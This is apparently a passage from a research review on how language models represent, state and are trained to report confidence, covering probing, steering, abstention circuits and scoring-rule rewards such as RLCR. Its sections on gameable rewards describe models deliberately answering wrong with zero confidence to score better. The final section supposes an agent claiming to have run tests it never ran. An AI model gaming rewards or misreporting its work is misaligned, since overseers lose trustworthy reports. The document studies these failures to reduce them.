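P(IK) comes from an extra output that is trained separately. Ordinary assistants don't have this output and can only state their confidence as a number in text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared that number with the information inside the network in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families.

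A network represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights define a *direction*, and the probe's output depends only on how far the activations lie along it. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

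In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation between test questions, and the stated-confidence probe explained up to 85%. The accuracy information was present at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

The two directions were nearly *orthogonal*, or perpendicular. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Pushing the activations along one direction therefore barely changes the other probe's reading.

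The two readings can still be related, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. To account for this, Miao and Ungar compared groups of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle was between 76 and 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random groups. The network therefore seems to encode stated confidence separately from accuracy, so the number a model writes is more than an inflated copy of the accuracy signal.

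To find out whether the stated-confidence direction controls what the model writes, they used *steering*, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They gave the model 11 versions of each prompt, with instructions that ranged from cautious to confident. For each question, they averaged the activations from the runs in which the model stated more than 75%, and subtracted the average from the runs in which it stated less than 25%. The question is the same on both sides, so its topic and difficulty cancel out. Averaging over questions gives a steering vector $v$, which they added to the activations $h$ as the model wrote its rating:

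$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The ratings rose with the steering strength $\alpha$. On competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average rating was 18% at $\alpha = -0.75$, 45% without steering and 86% at $\alpha = +0.75$. A vector built from mathematics problems also shifted ratings on trivia. Vectors from pretrained models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training had not removed this mechanism.

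A single steering strength moves all ratings up or down together, but calibration requires a different correction for each question, so Miao and Ungar chose the strength separately for each one. If the accuracy probe gave 30% on a problem where the model would rate itself at 65%, they looked up the strength that brings the average rating to 30% and applied it as the model wrote its rating. On the mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

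The results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that models have the knowledge and fail only to report it. The improved numbers came from a probe that the researchers had trained on graded answers, and steering only made the model write them down. An engineer with access to the network could skip the steering and print the probe's output. The network contains the information needed for a good estimate, but it may never have combined that information into an estimate it could report.

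The mismatch was worse when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. By a different measure, which compares average activations, the two directions were weakly aligned when the prompt asked only for a rating (cosine similarity up to 0.26) and opposed when it asked for both (as low as −0.63). The request to solve the problem seems to be enough to cause this change. Miao and Ungar attribute it to the reasoning process, but their prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned about anything.

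Similar gaps appear in other kinds of work. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes on a forecasting model recovered a well-calibrated confidence, which the model's stated probability distorted. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that when a network ran computations on corrupted input, its activations clearly registered the corruption, but its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible. If the same holds for coding agents, one that misread a file early on could report high confidence in a fix simply because the fix looks normal.

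### The components that inflate the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it in the transcript with the correct one, changed nothing else, and measured how the model's preference for high ratings shifted. They focused on cases where the correct answer lowered the model's confidence, because in those cases the high rating depended on the model's own error.

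Each layer of such a network has *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and an *MLP block*, which processes each token separately. The inflation came mainly from a small set of these components in the middle and later layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, eight of the ten most important components were the same across three sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings over low ones.

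Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the top ten components while the models rated their answers. When they replaced the components' outputs with a fixed average, Llama 3.2 3B's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018, where zero is perfect calibration. Its Brier score was still 0.161. These figures don't show that the ratings had become informative, because a model that was right 20% of the time and always reported 20% would score about the same on both measures.

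A gentler intervention, which shifted the outputs without overwriting them, had a higher ECE of 0.063 but a lower Brier score of 0.146. The answers were the same, so the gentler version probably preserved more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Suppressing the inflation can lower stated confidence, but any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has to come from elsewhere in the network.

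### How a model comes to answer at all

Models often give no confidence rating, so they can show doubt only by declining to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

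Some test questions had no definite answer, and others came without a document needed to answer them. The margin was generally lower for these questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.811. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, meaning the models still favoured an answer. Model averages ranged from 11% for Qwen3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

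Nguyen and colleagues trace this to a "circuit" that typically includes about 5% of a model's attention heads and MLP blocks. Components in earlier layers build up a preference for answering, and later ones push towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse it.

Multiplying the late components' output by as much as 1,000 left the number of unjustified answers largely unchanged. Training a small separate network on the circuit's activations to decide whether to answer worked better. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the model's own margin, and it wrongly abstained less than half as often. Like the accuracy probe, the network needed labelled examples to make good use of information already in the activations.

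*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a March 2025 post by Anthropic, reports that one of the company's Claude models declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that familiar subjects activate internal features that switch it off. The model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

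IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. Claude declined to answer, but it stopped refusing when they added internal signals of familiarity.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) steered another model to refuse questions about known subjects or to invent details about unknown ones. They had found the relevant directions in the pretrained version of the model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training had apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

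Familiarity is a sensible cue, but a model can be familiar with a subject without knowing the fact in question. A scientist's name may appear on hundreds of papers in the training text, none of which gives a date of birth. A mechanism like Claude's would then let the model answer a question about the scientist's birthday with a guess. Familiarity can also accompany a false belief. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the familiarity features still worked on this wrong answer.

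In these accounts, Claude declines to answer by default, while the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested answer by default. The developers trained these models differently, and an unfamiliar name is a different problem from a missing document. Models may not all make this choice in the same way.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

If a model has information about its own accuracy but reports it poorly, training it to report that information should help. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models this way and then examined what the models had learned.

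The models were given a multiple-choice question and predicted the probability they would assign to the correct option. As with P(IK), they made the prediction before answering, through an added output. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and each test used topics left out of the training.

Before training, the percentages that the models stated were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that part of that rise could come from reading the models' confidence from an added output instead of from their text.

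They then compared the trained confidence with *consistency*, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. If a question has $M$ options and the model gives them probabilities $p_1$ to $p_M$, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}.$$

Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all the probability on one. In a capable model, consistency rises with accuracy because the options it favors are usually right. A correlation of 0.73 with accuracy could therefore come largely from tracking consistency.

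The trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on medical questions from specialities left out of the training. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for consistency.

The likely reason is that the arithmetic test resembled its training data more closely than the medical test did. The arithmetic models trained on easy addition and harder multiplication, and were tested on easy multiplication. In medicine, the left-out topics, such as ophthalmology, were further from anything in the training set. When models trained on arithmetic answered medical or academic questions, their confidence followed consistency instead. Confidence also matched consistency more closely on individual questions that were less like the training data.

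The models' confidence came to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers read the confidence from the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but tracked accuracy much less. The network computes its answer probabilities at the end, so the trained confidence was not simply a copy of them.

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because it draws on the model's own state and works on any subject. They compare accuracy tracking to an observer's third-person knowledge. A teacher who has marked hundreds of a pupil's sums can predict how the pupil will do on the next one, but can tell little from them about the pupil's history essays. Neither skill is a general ability to tell what the model does and doesn't know.

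### An unknown birthday and a popular myth

Checking whether a model repeats its answer works well for detecting guesses but fails for detecting falsehoods it has learned. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. In a similar hypothetical case, a model must choose among four dates with no information about which is right. In another, it has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains and repeats it every time. The table compares these two cases with a fact the model has learned well and one it has learned only partly.

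| Four-option question | Probability of the right option | Probability of the favourite | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Half-remembered fact | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Unknown birthday | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Popular myth | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

For the birthday, a consistency of 0 correctly signals a guess. A user without access to the model's internals could discover this by asking the question several times and comparing the dates. But the myth is as consistent as the well-known fact, so asking again would produce the same wrong answer and make it look more reliable.

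The experiments contain many errors of the second kind. The trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B was far too high on many medical questions for which the model reliably chose a wrong option. This confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many of the questions.

More training on the same signal may not solve this. A model has no direct access to the truth, and Yax and colleagues argue that a falsehood repeated often enough in its training text can leave the same internal traces as a true belief. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models' internal states looked just the same when they recalled wrong facts as when they answered correctly. But it also cites evidence that a network sometimes encodes the right answer while it writes a wrong one. A probe might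 therefore catch a falsehood if the network has also stored the correction. If the network has stored only the falsehood, the correction has to come from an outside source, either a search or a graded record of similar questions.

Training a model to be consistent wouldn't correct the myth either, because a model that always repeats the same myth is already consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models to give compatible responses to related inputs, which often requires no outside source of truth. This could reduce contradictions, including those between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour. But if the training taught a model to give the same wrong birthday every time, it would remove the warning that varying answers provide, and the model still wouldn't know the date.

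Most questions near the boundary of a model's knowledge involve facts it has only partly learned, which makes the boundary hard to teach. A common method trains a model to answer the questions it got right and say "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that this method counts lucky guesses as knowledge. They used a probe of the network to find the quarter of questions most clearly inside or outside its knowledge, and trained only on those.

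Training Llama 3 8B on cleaner data improved its combined score for answering questions it knows and declining those it doesn't. On trivia, the score rose from 74.4 out of 100 with the common method to 77.1. On SimpleQA, it rose from 25.4 to 30.7, so the model still has a poor sense of its limits on hard factual questions.

### Self-knowledge or a useful cue

These results could mean that a network can learn to use information about itself that outside observers lack. They could also mean that it has learned cues that usually go with being right, such as an easy question or a familiar name. Consistency fits both readings, because it is a fact about the model's own state but only a cue to whether the answer is true. The difference may not matter to someone deciding which answers to check, as long as the cue works. It matters for new kinds of questions, where the cue may fail without warning.

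If a model has private information about its own knowledge, it should predict its own successes better than another model can. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. They compared each model's P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer. On trivia questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model's estimates reflected something about its own knowledge, but the differences were small.

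They also trained both models on the same record of right and wrong answers. B predicted B's results better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted A's results equally well, at 0.863.

Later tests with larger models found that a model has little or no advantage in predicting its own correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers itself.

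For predicting which of a model's answers were right, a broad record of past results helped more than being that model. Xiao and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the results of eight models and another on the results of Llama 3.1 8B alone. The first predicted which of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.890, and the second with an AUROC of 0.857.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. The three models in their study were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. If Llama and Gemma usually succeed on the same questions, a probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly will also predict Llama's success fairly well. It could match a probe on Llama's own activations without any access to Llama.

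They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations beat probes on another model's by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew from there, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts. Models differ in which facts they have stored, but any model can estimate the difficulty of an algebra problem from its text.

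On this evidence, models have some private information about their factual knowledge, but most of what predicts their success is available to others. The result comes from probes, which researchers train and read, so a model could have this private information and still base its stated confidence on something else.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this problem "causal bypass", in which a model's report about itself may be accurate without depending on the internal state it describes. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.40 to the opening date of an obscure bridge and report 40% confidence. The report might depend on that internal probability, or only on a learned pattern that dates of obscure bridges are usually hard.

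Comparing a model's report with the facts can't distinguish these explanations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out stricter requirements. Besides being accurate, the report must change when the internal state changes. The state must also influence the report entirely within the network, so a report doesn't qualify if the model produces it by rereading its own answer and noticing something odd. The report must also come from a representation of that state, rather than translate the state directly into words.

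The decisive experiment is to keep the question fixed, change the model's internal accuracy signal, and see whether its stated confidence changes too. Miao and Ungar's steering doesn't settle this, because they steered along the stated-confidence direction. Steering along the accuracy direction would be more informative. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the stated confidence might barely change, though later layers could still connect them.

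Related tests give little reason to assume that models report their internal states reliably. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight models whether someone had interfered with their computation. Confidence in the report predicted whether it was correct in only two of the models, with AUROCs of 0.647 and 0.587. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it after training on the same data.

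Training may connect a model's reports to its internal signals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass* describes models that learned to report low-level internal signals, such as the activity of individual neurons. Deliberately changing those signals during training made the reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The activity of a neuron is much simpler than the probability of being right, so the result may not extend to confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* proposes training a model to state the confidence that a probe finds inside it, but leaves open whether this would sharpen or degrade the internal signal.

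## Training models to state honest probabilities

A model can have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. One way to narrow that gap is to check each answer during training and give a reward that depends on both whether the answer is correct and how confident the model said it was. If overstating confidence leads to lower rewards than reporting it honestly, training should discourage overstatement.

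### Why the honest number earns the most

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best average score by stating their true chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training reward from it. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives the usual point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $c$:

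$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $c = p$, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true probability of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. A reward based only on correctness would average 0.60 in both cases.

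If an honest model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. Switching from an answer with a 40% chance of being right to one with a 60% chance raises its expected reward from 0.16 to 0.36.

This reward is closely related to the exam penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Imagine that the model takes the exam at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, and that stating $c$ means answering at each threshold below $c$ and abstaining at each one above it. If threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, the totals for a right and a wrong answer are

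$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2,$$

which are the two RLCR rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a general version of this link. One stated number can thus replace a separate test at each threshold.

### Rewards that a model can game

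The reward has to include the point for a right answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that says 60% and is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrong and states 0% confidence loses nothing. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only the Brier penalty, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

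The weight on the squared error also matters. If it is doubled, an honest model's expected reward is $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. On those questions, the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which scores 0. In a test that required reading several documents, doubling the penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With RLCR's single penalty, accuracy was 63% and 20%. Some of the models trained on gameable rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

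*Rewarding Doubt* instead uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus for correctness can fully offset such a penalty. With a bonus of one point, a model scores higher on average by answering wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues found that the logarithmic rule could work if they weighted the penalty lightly enough.

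RLCR treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model expresses doubt by giving a low confidence score. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a Brier penalty with a reward for abstention that depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. "I don't know" earns about 0.44 points if one of those attempts is right and five are wrong, and loses about 0.44 if five are right and one is wrong. When every attempt abstains, the reward is zero and training doesn't push the model further towards abstaining. The method takes confidence from token probabilities, so users see only an answer or "I don't know". Its reported expected calibration error (ECE) was 30.8% lower on average across two models and three sets of questions.

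### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, a pretrained model. They trained the first on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They trained the second version on 15,000 mathematics problems. For each question or problem, the model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong, and stated its confidence as a number.

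The study compared RLCR with the pretrained model and with a version trained on right-or-wrong rewards. It also tested that version paired with a second 7-billion-parameter network that had learned to predict when the first model's answers were right. The new tasks were question sets that the models had not trained on.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy, familiar tasks | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE | AUROC |
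|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | The same, plus second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Pretrained model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
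| | The same, plus second network | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. RLCR removed nearly all of that calibration error and lost less than one point of accuracy. Its advantage on mathematics was smaller, and the second network was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

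MIT EECS's own account, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. That matches the HotpotQA result, but on new tasks the reduction was about half, and the remaining ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 is large. If a model claims 80% confidence and is right 58% of the time, its stated confidence is a poor guide to which work to check. On new tasks, RLCR models also assigned contradictory answers confidences that totaled more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than for models trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

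Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its doubts. Prompting the HotpotQA model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis. In the mathematics version, a short round of fine-tuning on better analyses before RLCR improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on new tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

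### Confidence values that a model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can't reward a confidence level that the model never states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three open reasoning models answer mathematics questions and state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%, which leaves reinforcement learning few low values to reward. Wrong answers clustered on the same few high values as right ones.

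Suppose a model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value earns an expected reward $u_i$, and the average over all values is $J$. Training pushes the model towards value $i$ with a strength of

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

so a value that the model rarely states gets a weak push, however good it is. Take questions on which the model is right 30% of the time, and suppose it only ever says 95% or 30%. If it says 30% in a fifth of its attempts, the push towards that honest number is about 0.07. If it says 30% once in a thousand attempts, the push is about 0.0004, or 160 times weaker. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question, and a batch of that size would contain even one such response only about 3% of the time.

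Qwen3 8B still used few different confidence values after Wang and colleagues trained it with RLCR. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers conclude that the model mainly shifted between a few values it used often to get its average confidence right. This conclusion is too pessimistic. RLCR also raised the average AUROC on mathematics benchmarks from 0.72 to 0.82, so the model had evidently learned something about which of its answers were wrong.

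Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning that makes the model use a wider range of numbers before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and calculate the share that are right.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result, counted as 0% or 100%. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%.
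3. Select equal numbers of responses for every target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solves many questions every time or never.
4. Fine-tune the model to imitate the confidence in all of these responses, but the reasoning and answers only in the correct ones. It learns to doubt bad solutions without learning to write them.
5. Run reinforcement learning with a confidence reward as before.

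Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered expected calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks. It also raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 and accuracy by almost two points. CalibSFT improved calibration with all four of the other reinforcement learning methods in the study too.

On eight general-reasoning benchmarks that the training had not covered, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182, but AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713. The stated probabilities became more realistic on average but not much better at distinguishing errors from correct answers. This is roughly what one would expect if trained confidence tracks accuracy mainly on familiar kinds of questions, as Yax and colleagues found. Fine-tuning alone lowered AUROC on these benchmarks from 0.657 to 0.612, so both stages seem necessary.

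Another recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as the confidence it gives at the end.

### What changes inside the model

A model could lower its ECE simply by stating lower probabilities. To find out what else training changes, Guo, Gu and colleagues trained models to express doubt in two ways and examined their errors and internal activity (*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, 2026).

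In the first method, the model stated a confidence score, $c$, at the end of its response. The reward was $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward with the terms rearranged. Accuracy on factual questions rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had also learned to separate right answers from wrong ones.

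Training also cut the share of wrong answers that were strongly overconfident, with a stated confidence above 70%, from 88.6% to 3.9%. The model was still wrong about as often, but it now usually expressed doubt when it was. The exact shares need some caution because the paper defines these categories by stated confidence but also describes having a language model sort the errors without regard to stated confidence.

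Before training, the model gave high confidence digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, its later layers shifted many wrong answers towards low digits, while its internal representations stayed broadly the same. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that training strengthened a weak existing signal. Their interpretation fits the evidence that networks hold information about their own accuracy, but comparing the model before and after training doesn't prove that its stated confidence depends on that information.

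The second way was a special marker that the model writes during its reasoning when a step seems unreliable. The rewards were 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If using the marker doesn't change the answer, it pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p),$$

or when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The training therefore builds in a threshold, and anyone who wants warnings at 90% would have to change the rewards.

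Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, since the share of responses that reached a final answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%. The trained model still got about 71% of the questions wrong, so even if it had put a marker on every response, most of the markers would have been justified.

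This training altered the later layers much more than the confidence score did. The markers appeared throughout the responses, early enough for a search to supply the missing fact. Early markers could matter even more for an agent, which may act on a mistaken belief long before it reports a final confidence.

### Repairing the reward model

Scoring rules require labels for whether each answer was right, but preference training usually has only a record of which of two answers people preferred. Leng and colleagues corrected their reward models' bias toward high confidence in two ways, neither of which requires such labels.

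One method retrains the reward model. Researchers took pairs of preferred and rejected answers and attached random confidence scores, high or low, to copies of each. They trained the reward model to favour high scores on preferred answers and low scores on rejected ones. They then used the corrected reward model to train the assistant with ordinary preference training.

The other method leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. It removes the confidence score $s$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), has the reward model rate the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares that rating with a running average $\bar r$. The assistant then receives

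$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

An answer rated one point above average gains 0.8 points if the assistant states 90% and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed.

For Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, ordinary preference training gave an ECE of 0.173. Retraining the reward model lowered ECE to 0.121, and correcting its output lowered it to 0.046. Both methods slightly raised accuracy, but AUROC stayed below 0.6. On grade-school mathematics without written reasoning, the two methods lowered ECE from 0.884 to 0.839 and 0.803, respectively. The assistant was still almost certain of its answers, though only about one in ten was right.

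The second formula helps to explain why these repairs fall short. It is linear in $s$, so an assistant gets the highest expected reward by stating 100% if it expects an above-average rating and 0% if it expects a below-average one. This moves confidence in the right direction, but the reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so the assistant has no incentive to state 60%. The formula also treats a well-rated answer as correct, so an assistant can be rewarded for stating high confidence in a persuasive error.

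### Answers with many claims, or no right answer

A single confidence score gives little information about a biography with thirty facts. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore trained models to split an answer into separate claims and give a confidence for each. When they simply added a Brier term for each claim to the reward for factual accuracy, about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9.

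They blame two things. As the model improves, most of its claims are right, so high confidence is usually safe. Reinforcement learning also compares whole answers that make different claims, so differences in the claims themselves obscure differences in how well the model judged them.

The CURE method keeps the claims fixed while the model learns to state its confidence in them. Another language model corrects the confidence numbers after a check against web evidence, and the first model learns to prefer the corrected version. CURE then trains the first model for factual accuracy, with rewards that don't apply to the confidence text.

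CURE did modestly better than the best version of the combined reward on one benchmark, getting 84.4% of claims right with an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 83.9% and 0.621. The combined reward had a slightly better Brier score, where lower is better, at 0.188 against 0.195. Neither score is good, since giving every claim a confidence of 84% would have scored about 0.13. CURE's confidence scores are mainly useful for helping users remove the least certain claims.

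Even these claims can be checked, but many requests, such as judging whether a research idea is new or a software design is sound, have no agreed result to put in the formula. Tan and colleagues list partial credit as an open problem and warn that grading mistakes can carry over into a model's confidence. For example, a coding agent whose reward comes from a test suite will learn to predict only whether its fix passes the tests.

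### Users who dislike hedges, and deployed models

Leng and colleagues found little sign on two general tests of conversation and problem solving that these rewards make an assistant less pleasant to use, a concern that might keep developers from adopting them. On MT-Bench, the first test, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 after ordinary preference training, and 8.05 and 7.87 with the two repairs. These results show that the repairs preserve ordinary answers. But neither test required the assistant to state its confidence, so we don't know from them whether people would welcome more frequent expressions of doubt.

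A stated probability can be kept separate from the prose. Software could use it to decide when to search or ask a stronger model, and show the user only the answer. *RLMF*, a method from Google and Yale, first calibrates the scores and then turns them into natural hedges suited to the context. This lets a developer adjust the tone without retraining the underlying estimate, though removing every hedge would also hide the uncertainty from readers.

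There is no clear public evidence that any developer uses a scoring-rule reward in a deployed model, but developers publish few details of their rewards, so some may already use one. Companies do take part in the research. Google has worked on *RLMF*, and researchers at Amazon's AWS AI Labs co-wrote *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues), a study of calibration-aware training. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* lists human feedback, external tools, document retrieval and fact-checking systems among OpenAI's measures against hallucination, but a developer could use all of these with a reward that ignores stated confidence. The published experiments with scoring-rule rewards mostly involve models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the effect of these rewards on the leading commercial models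 is unknown.

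## Whether agents can predict and report the success of their own work

Scoring-rule rewards have mostly trained models to judge an answer they have just written. An agent that estimates its chance of success at the start of a software repair has to judge work it hasn't done yet. The outcome depends on files it hasn't opened, mistakes it may not notice, and whether it stops too soon. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) adapt P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, to this kind of work as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed".

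A forecast of success is also different from a report that the work is done. Judging forecasts takes a long record of outcomes, but a report such as "I ran the tests and they passed" is either true or false and can be checked against a log of the agent's actions. An agent could forecast well and still claim to have run tests it never ran, or describe its work accurately without knowing whether the fix will work.

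### Forecasts before, during and after a repair

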